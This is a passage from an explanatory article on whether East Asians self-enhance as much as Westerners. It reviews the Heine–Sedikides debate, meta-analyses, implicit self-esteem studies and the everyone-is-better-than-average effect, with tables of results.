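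These results count against the idea that Westerners overestimate themselves more than East Asians in every setting. But they do not show that East Asians self-enhance, and Kim and colleagues suspect that all the groups judged themselves fairly realistically. Money was at stake, and students had time to think about their chances. Riddles and picture puzzles may also matter too little to people's self-image to make them want to self-enhance. The first study was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference between groups, but it could have missed a small one.

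### Implicit self-esteem

Measures of implicit self-esteem give people less opportunity to present themselves modestly. Gaertner and colleagues cite timed word-sorting studies in which Japanese and Chinese participants associated pleasant words more readily with themselves than with another person, even their best friend. People in Japan, Singapore and Thailand also prefer the letters in their own names to other letters. Kitayama, who co-wrote the 1999 paper with Heine, helped show that Japanese people favour the numbers in their birthdays.

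In *Tactical Self-Enhancement in China*, Cai, Sedikides and colleagues (2011) measured how modest people naturally were and also prompted some participants to behave modestly. Among the Chinese participants, both kinds of modesty were associated with low self-esteem on questionnaires but high implicit self-esteem. Modest Americans also reported lower self-esteem, but their modesty was unrelated to their implicit self-esteem. Cai's explanation, in the South China Morning Post's *Modesty's value differs East to West*, is that Chinese people feel better about themselves deep down when they act modestly.

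The experimental prompt suggests that modest behaviour can raise implicit self-esteem in China, not merely accompany it. But Heine could accept this result, because a Chinese person who behaves modestly is living up to their culture's idea of a good person. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether to call the resulting good feeling self-enhancement.

Heine replies that research on implicit self-esteem measures how much people like themselves, not how competent they think they are. People who like themselves can still believe they are average at most things. The reaction times in this research also can't reveal bias in the way better-than-average ratings can, because there is no benchmark for how much self-liking is warranted. But they are evidence against the idea that Japanese people lack positive feelings about themselves.

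### What people want and what makes them feel better

In *Wanting to Be Great and Better but Not Average*, Gaertner, Sedikides and Cai (2012) asked Chinese and American students what feedback they wanted. Both groups wanted to hear that they were excellent and how they could improve, and were less interested in hearing that they were average. This is more direct evidence of motive than trait ratings are, because people can want praise without believing they have earned it. It also suggests that self-improvement need not replace self-enhancement, as it seems to in Heine's account of Japan. But the study's East Asian participants were Chinese, and Heine's evidence for self-criticism comes mostly from Japan.

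Sedikides and colleagues describe related research in which Chinese and American participants divided an imaginary sum of money among three parts of themselves: the individual self (what makes a person unique), the relational self (their close relationships) and the collective self (their group memberships). Participants from both countries gave the most to the individual self and the least to the collective self. In another study, participants from both countries listed their goals for the future and assigned more than half of them to the individual self. These results are evidence against the assumption that East Asians value themselves mainly as members of relationships and groups. They are weaker evidence about self-enhancement, because someone can care a great deal about their individual self and still judge it accurately or harshly.

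If the motive matters in East Asia, satisfying it might also go with feeling well. The Taiwanese students in the 2008 study therefore completed questionnaires on depression, stress, well-being and satisfaction with life. Gaertner and colleagues estimated how much a student's self-rating rose, on the six-point scale, for each extra point of importance the student gave a trait. They compared students one standard deviation on either side of the average for each measure:

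| Measure | Rise among less well-adjusted students | Rise among better-adjusted students |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Stress | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Well-being | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.29 | 0.49 |

All the students tended to rate themselves more highly on traits that mattered to them, but the better-adjusted students did so more strongly. Self-enhancement on less important traits was unrelated to adjustment. The pattern was similar for individualistic and collectivistic traits, which suggests that personal importance matters more than a trait's category.

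Gaertner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether self-enhancement improves adjustment or adjustment increases self-enhancement. A habit of answering questionnaires favourably could also produce much the same pattern, because someone with this habit would claim the traits they value and report little depression. Kim and colleagues raise this concern about the wider literature. In their own studies, which measured illusions through bets, neither positive nor negative illusions were significantly related to life satisfaction.

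O'Mara, Gaertner and colleagues (2012) tested whether self-enhancement causes greater well-being in *A longitudinal-experimental test of the panculturality of self-enhancement*. They measured the well-being of Chinese and American participants, later assigned them at random to enhance or belittle themselves on a quality important to them, and then measured their well-being again. Self-enhancement improved well-being in both countries. Random assignment makes it unlikely that this result arose because happier people chose to self-enhance. The experiment shows that Chinese people can benefit from self-enhancement, but because participants were told what to do, it doesn't show how often Chinese people self-enhance unprompted.

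## Why the meta-analyses disagree, and what a better-than-average rating measures

To find out how East Asians usually rate themselves, Heine and Hamamura searched in July 2005 for published studies that compared East Asians with Westerners on any measure of self-enhancement. They analysed East Asians living in the West as a separate group. They left out studies of a single culture, which cannot measure a difference between cultures. This also excluded evidence about whether East Asians self-enhance at all, such as Suzuki and Yamagishi's experiment in Japan on payment for accuracy.

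### A steady gap and an unsteady zero

The search produced 91 comparisons between East Asians in Asia and Westerners. Westerners self-enhanced more in 88 of them, and the average between-culture effect was 0.84. The gap appeared with 29 of the 30 methods, all except the timed word-sorting test of implicit self-esteem. East Asians living in the West usually scored between the other two groups, which would be expected if living in a culture affects how people judge themselves.

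The within-culture effects averaged 0.87 for Westerners and −0.01 for East Asians. The East Asian figure might suggest that East Asians judge themselves without bias, but few of the individual results were near zero. Of the 46 results, 24 showed self-criticism and 22 showed self-enhancement, and they ranged from −1.20 to 1.22. Much of this variation depended on the method:

| Method | East Asians | Westerners |
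|---|---|---|
| Better-than-average ratings | 0.38 | 1.31 |
| Own risk of negative events, relative to the average person | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| The 12 other methods | −0.24 | 0.68 |

The 12 other methods include false-uniqueness estimates, comparisons with peers' ratings, and persistence after success or failure. Both groups score about 0.6 lower on these methods than on better-than-average ratings. The gap between the groups therefore stays at about 0.9, but the East Asian effect changes from positive to negative.

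This makes −0.01 a poor summary of how East Asians see themselves. Seventeen of the 46 East Asian results came from the first two methods in the table and 29 from the others. A simple average of the figures for these two sets of results gives

$$\frac{17 \times 0.38 + 29 \times (-0.24)}{46} \approx -0.01.$$

If researchers had used the methods in the opposite proportions, the same calculation would have given 0.15. The between-culture effect depends less on the mix of methods because changing the method tends to move both groups in the same direction.

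Heine and Hamamura consider two explanations. Comparisons with an average person might be sensitive enough to detect a weak self-enhancement motive in East Asians that other methods miss, or they might make everyone look more self-enhancing than they are. They prefer the second because they doubt that so many other methods would all underestimate self-enhancement. They concede that those methods have faults too. For example, peers' ratings may be a poor benchmark, and persistence may not be a strong test of self-enhancement.

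Modesty on questionnaires is unlikely to have caused the low scores, because Japanese students scored lower in the papers reporting the behavioural experiments on the intelligence test and persistence (an average of −0.69) than in the questionnaire studies (0.04).

Gaertner and colleagues object that Heine and Hamamura combined individualistic and collectivistic attributes. If most studies asked about qualities that Westerners value, both theories would predict low East Asian scores. That could explain a low average, but it does not easily explain why the same people answer differently when asked about the same subject in different ways. In a 1995 study by Heine and Lehman, Japanese students said they were less likely than the average student to experience misfortunes. When they estimated the chances for themselves and for their peers as percentages, they rated their own risk as higher.

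### Two sets of inclusion rules

The 2005 meta-analysis by Sedikides, Gaertner and Vevea instead tested whether people self-enhance more on the attributes that they or their culture value. East Asians could show this pattern even if they had no overall bias, for example by rating themselves above average on loyalty and below average on uniqueness.

According to Sedikides and colleagues, a study counted only if participants rated themselves in comparison with another person and the researchers had established beforehand which attributes mattered to participants. For individualistic and collectivistic attributes, this meant attribute validation, which tests whether people see the attributes as individualistic or collectivistic. Researchers who skip this step can disagree about what they are measuring. Gaertner and colleagues point out that Markus and Kitayama classified "hardworking" as individualistic,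 while Heine and Lehman classified it as collectivistic.

In the studies with validated attributes, East Asians self-enhanced more on collectivistic attributes than on individualistic ones, and Westerners did the reverse. East Asians also self-enhanced more than Westerners on collectivistic attributes. Studies without validated attributes showed no clear pattern. A second analysis used each participant's own ratings of importance instead of classifying the attributes. People self-enhanced more on attributes they considered more important, and this relationship was equally strong in both cultures.

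*Inclusion of additional studies yields different conclusions* (Heine, Kitayama and Hamamura, 2007) added six papers to the eight that Sedikides's side had used. All six contradicted the tactical model. Across all fourteen papers, East Asians and Westerners no longer differed in how they self-enhanced on independent and interdependent traits. Westerners still self-enhanced more on traits they considered important, but East Asians did not.

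Sedikides's side then reanalysed the larger collection, separating studies that had validated their attributes from those that had not. The tactical pattern returned. But Heine's side responded in *Which studies test whether self-enhancement is pancultural?* that the separation had also divided the results almost perfectly by method:

| Sedikides's classification | Better-than-average ratings | Other methods |
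|---|---|---|
| Validated and relevant | 27 effects | 2 effects |
| Unvalidated or irrelevant | 0 effects | 24 effects |

These numbers make it almost impossible to tell whether validation or the method produced the tactical pattern. Separating the two would require many more studies that use other methods with validated attributes, as well as better-than-average studies with unvalidated ones. Validation is a sensible precaution, since a wrongly classified trait could hide a real pattern. But the rule that participants must compare themselves with someone else already favours better-than-average studies, however carefully researchers chose the traits.

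The choice of method also affects the results on personal importance, which do not depend on classifying traits as individualistic or collectivistic. Hamamura, Heine and Takemoto, in *Why the Better-than-Average Effect is a Worse-than-Average Measure of Self-Enhancement* (2007), report that Heine's side found an average correlation between importance and East Asian self-enhancement of 0.20 in better-than-average studies and 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in studies using other methods. Heine and Hamamura had said that the other methods tended to show significant negative correlations. An average of 0.05 supports neither a general tendency for East Asians to be more self-critical on important traits nor the tactical model.

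Sedikides's result therefore depends on restricting the analysis mainly to comparisons with other people, and Heine's on including other methods. To choose between them, we need to know what better-than-average ratings measure.

### The everyone-is-better-than-average effect

In the 1990s, Yechiel Klar and Eilath Giladi found that people rate almost any member of a group they like above that group's average, including a student they have never met. People also rate a randomly chosen soap fragrance as more pleasant than the average fragrance in its group, which the wish to think well of oneself cannot explain. The effect reverses for groups that people dislike.

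Klar and Giladi argue that the effect arises because people find it easier to think about one individual than about a whole group. Someone comparing a student called Jennifer with the average student mainly considers whether Jennifer seems nice. Students generally do seem nice, so the person rates Jennifer above average, forgetting that the other students are just as nice. The same mistake can raise people's ratings of themselves.

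One can separate this mistake from any preference for oneself by adding a rating of a randomly chosen member of the group:

$$\text{self} - \text{average} = (\text{self} - \text{random other}) + (\text{random other} - \text{average}).$$

Suppose Anna rates herself 5.4 for kindness, a random student 5.0 and the average student 4.6. She places herself 0.8 points above average, but only 0.4 points of this come from favouring herself over another individual. The other 0.4 points are the everyone-is-better-than-average effect. Suppose Yuki gives herself 4.8, the random student 5.0 and the average student 4.6. She places herself 0.2 points above average, because

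$$0.2 = -0.2 + 0.4.$$

An ordinary better-than-average study would count Yuki as a self-enhancer, although she thinks less of herself than of a stranger.

The equation is always true, but it doesn't show what causes each part. Heine's side attributes the first part to motive and the second to a thinking error. This could be wrong if people are especially generous towards a named stranger, or reluctant to place themselves above one.

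Questions about the risk of misfortune have a similar problem. Most serious misfortunes are rare, so people correctly think they are unlikely to become alcoholics, for example, and then wrongly conclude that they are less likely to than the average student. This could explain why East Asians who compare themselves with an average person look optimistic about negative events but not about positive ones, which tend to be more common.

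In a 2003 study, Edward Chang and Kiyoshi Asakawa had participants compare their futures with a sibling's instead. The Japanese participants were pessimistic about themselves (−0.53), while Westerners were still mildly optimistic (0.29). Heine and Hamamura acknowledge that a sibling is not a random person, and affection or rivalry may have influenced these answers.

### Comparing oneself with a stranger

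Hamamura and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears when people rate a stranger. In their first study, 31 Japanese and 40 European Canadian students rated themselves, a fictitious student and most other students on the 15 attributes from Brown and Kobayashi's study. They knew only that the fictitious student was 20 years old, attended their university and was called Yumiko (in Japan) or Kate (in Canada).

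The second study had 97 Japanese and 46 European Canadian participants and used ten different traits. This time, students rated the fictitious student first, then themselves, each in direct comparison with the average student. A rating of 4 meant the same as average. The fictitious student was also always of the participant's own sex. The average ratings in the two studies were as follows:

| Study and group | Self | Fictitious student | Average or most students |
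|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Japanese | 4.40 | 4.72 | 4.04 |
| Study 1, European Canadians | 5.18 | 4.80 | 4.83 |
| Study 2, Japanese | 4.30 | 4.52 | 4 (fixed) |
| Study 2, European Canadians | 5.09 | 4.56 | 4 (fixed) |

In both studies, the Japanese students placed themselves above the average student but below the fictitious one. When Hamamura and colleagues used the fictitious student as the benchmark, the Japanese effects were −0.43 and −0.18, compared with 0.57 and 0.92 for European Canadians. The second Japanese effect fell just short of statistical significance. The results are therefore better evidence that Japanese self-enhancement disappeared than that self-criticism replaced it.

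In the first study, the Canadians unexpectedly did not rate Kate above most students. Hamamura and colleagues suspected that the Canadians had marked Kate down to make themselves look better, because they rated her immediately after themselves. They also suspected that the effect is harder to detect when people rate each target separately. The second study changed both the order and the question format, and the two groups then favoured the fictitious student to a similar degree. Because the order and format changed together, the results don't show which change mattered.

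Ratings of the fictitious student were almost unrelated to participants' self-esteem (a correlation of 0.04), which also suggests that the everyone-is-better-than-average effect has little to do with self-regard. Participants' ratings of themselves relative to the average student correlated with self-esteem at 0.52, but this correlation dropped to 0.40 when the benchmark was the fictitious student. If using a stranger as the benchmark isolates the self-enhancement motive, one might have expected the correlation to rise.

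Hamamura and colleagues also compared the share of people each method classified as self-enhancers. In the second study, 62% of the Japanese students rated themselves above the average student, and 32% rated themselves above the fictitious student. On a separate false-uniqueness measure, 44% were self-enhancers. Across all participants, including a group of Asian Canadians, the false-uniqueness results matched comparisons with the fictitious student better than comparisons with the average student. For the Japanese students alone, however, 44% is only a little closer to 32% than to 62%.

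Modesty remains a possible explanation for the Japanese results. Someone who wants to seem modest might find it easier to rate themselves above an anonymous average than above Yumiko. Researchers could help test this by paying Japanese students to judge accurately whether they had outscored one randomly chosen classmate. These judgments could also be checked against real scores, whereas there is no correct answer when students compare their personality with a fictitious student's.

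### Whether importance reveals a motive

Gaertner and colleagues argue that the everyone-is-better-than-average effect cannot explain all of East Asian self-enhancement, partly because people rate an individual above average only if they already see that individual positively. To explain Japanese better-than-average ratings by this effect, Heine's side must assume that Japanese people see themselves positively. This is a fair objection to any claim that Japanese people see themselves negatively. But people can have a mildly positive view of themselves, as they do of most students, without being motivated to see themselves as better than others.

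Their main argument is that a general habit of neglecting the group should raise ratings equally on traits that are important to the person and traits that are not. But in better-than-average studies, people in both cultures rate themselves higher on important traits, as the tactical model predicts.

This reply to Heine and Hamamura does not discuss the experiments with the fictitious student, which challenge its central assumption. Hamamura and colleagues reasoned that people express a good opinion of someone mainly through the most desirable traits. If Jennifer seems nice, people will call her warm and trustworthy, but they have less reason to call her punctual. The everyone-is-better-than-average effect should therefore be larger on important traits, even though it involves no wish to think well of oneself.

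They tested this by calculating, for each student, the correlation between a trait's importance and how far the student rated themselves above each benchmark. For the Japanese students, the average correlations were:

| Study | Compared with the average student | Compared with the fictitious student |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Study 2 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Combined | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Much of the Japanese pattern therefore seems to come from rating any individual, not just oneself, favourably on important traits. This weakens the claim that only a motive can explain the link with importance. Some of the link may remain, since the correlation of 0.16 in the larger second study was statistically significant, although the combined figure of 0.12 was not. Japanese students may enhance themselves slightly more on traits they value, even though they rate themselves below the stranger overall.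 The European Canadians' combined correlation fell less, from 0.41 to 0.34.

Sedikides and colleagues have further evidence that better-than-average ratings involve a motive. In experiments that Alicke and others published in 1995, people still rated themselves more favourably than a specific person, although the effect was smaller, and it persisted when they were mentally occupied with another task. In 2012, Jonathon Brown found that people self-enhanced more on important traits even when comparing themselves with one other person. Heine and Hamamura agree that better-than-average ratings partly reflect a motive among Americans. None of this establishes how much a motive contributes to the effect in Japan.

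Gaertner and colleagues also point out that East Asians who self-enhance tend to be better adjusted, including in studies that don't ask people to compare themselves with an average person. Jenny Kurman, for example, compared people's ratings of their academic performance with their actual performance. The link with adjustment is good evidence that self-enhancement is psychologically relevant in East Asia, but it cannot show that East Asians generally self-enhance, because it can exist whether the group's average bias is positive, zero or negative.

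Some Chinese evidence conflicts more directly with the pattern in Heine and Hamamura's meta-analysis. In a 2013 study by Erica Hepper, Sedikides and Huajian Cai, participants reported how typical various habits were of them. Chinese participants scored higher than Westerners on a set of habits that included believing oneself to be better than average and expecting a better future than other people, but lower on seeking and enjoying praise. The study relied on people recognising these habits in themselves, but it is another reason not to assume that results from Japan apply to China.

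### The larger meta-analysis

Zell and colleagues later combined 291 samples from 124 articles, with more than 950,000 participants. They found a larger better-than-average effect among European Americans than among East Asians, especially on individualistic traits. The overall difference is consistent with Heine and Hamamura's results, but its size depended on the type of trait, which fits Sedikides's view that culture influences on which traits people self-enhance.

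The effect was also larger when participants compared themselves with others in a single question than when they rated themselves and others separately. This is consistent with Klar and Giladi's research, which found the everyone-is-better-than-average effect more consistently with single questions. The meta-analysis covers only the better-than-average effect, so it cannot resolve the dispute over whether other methods would also show East Asian self-enhancement.
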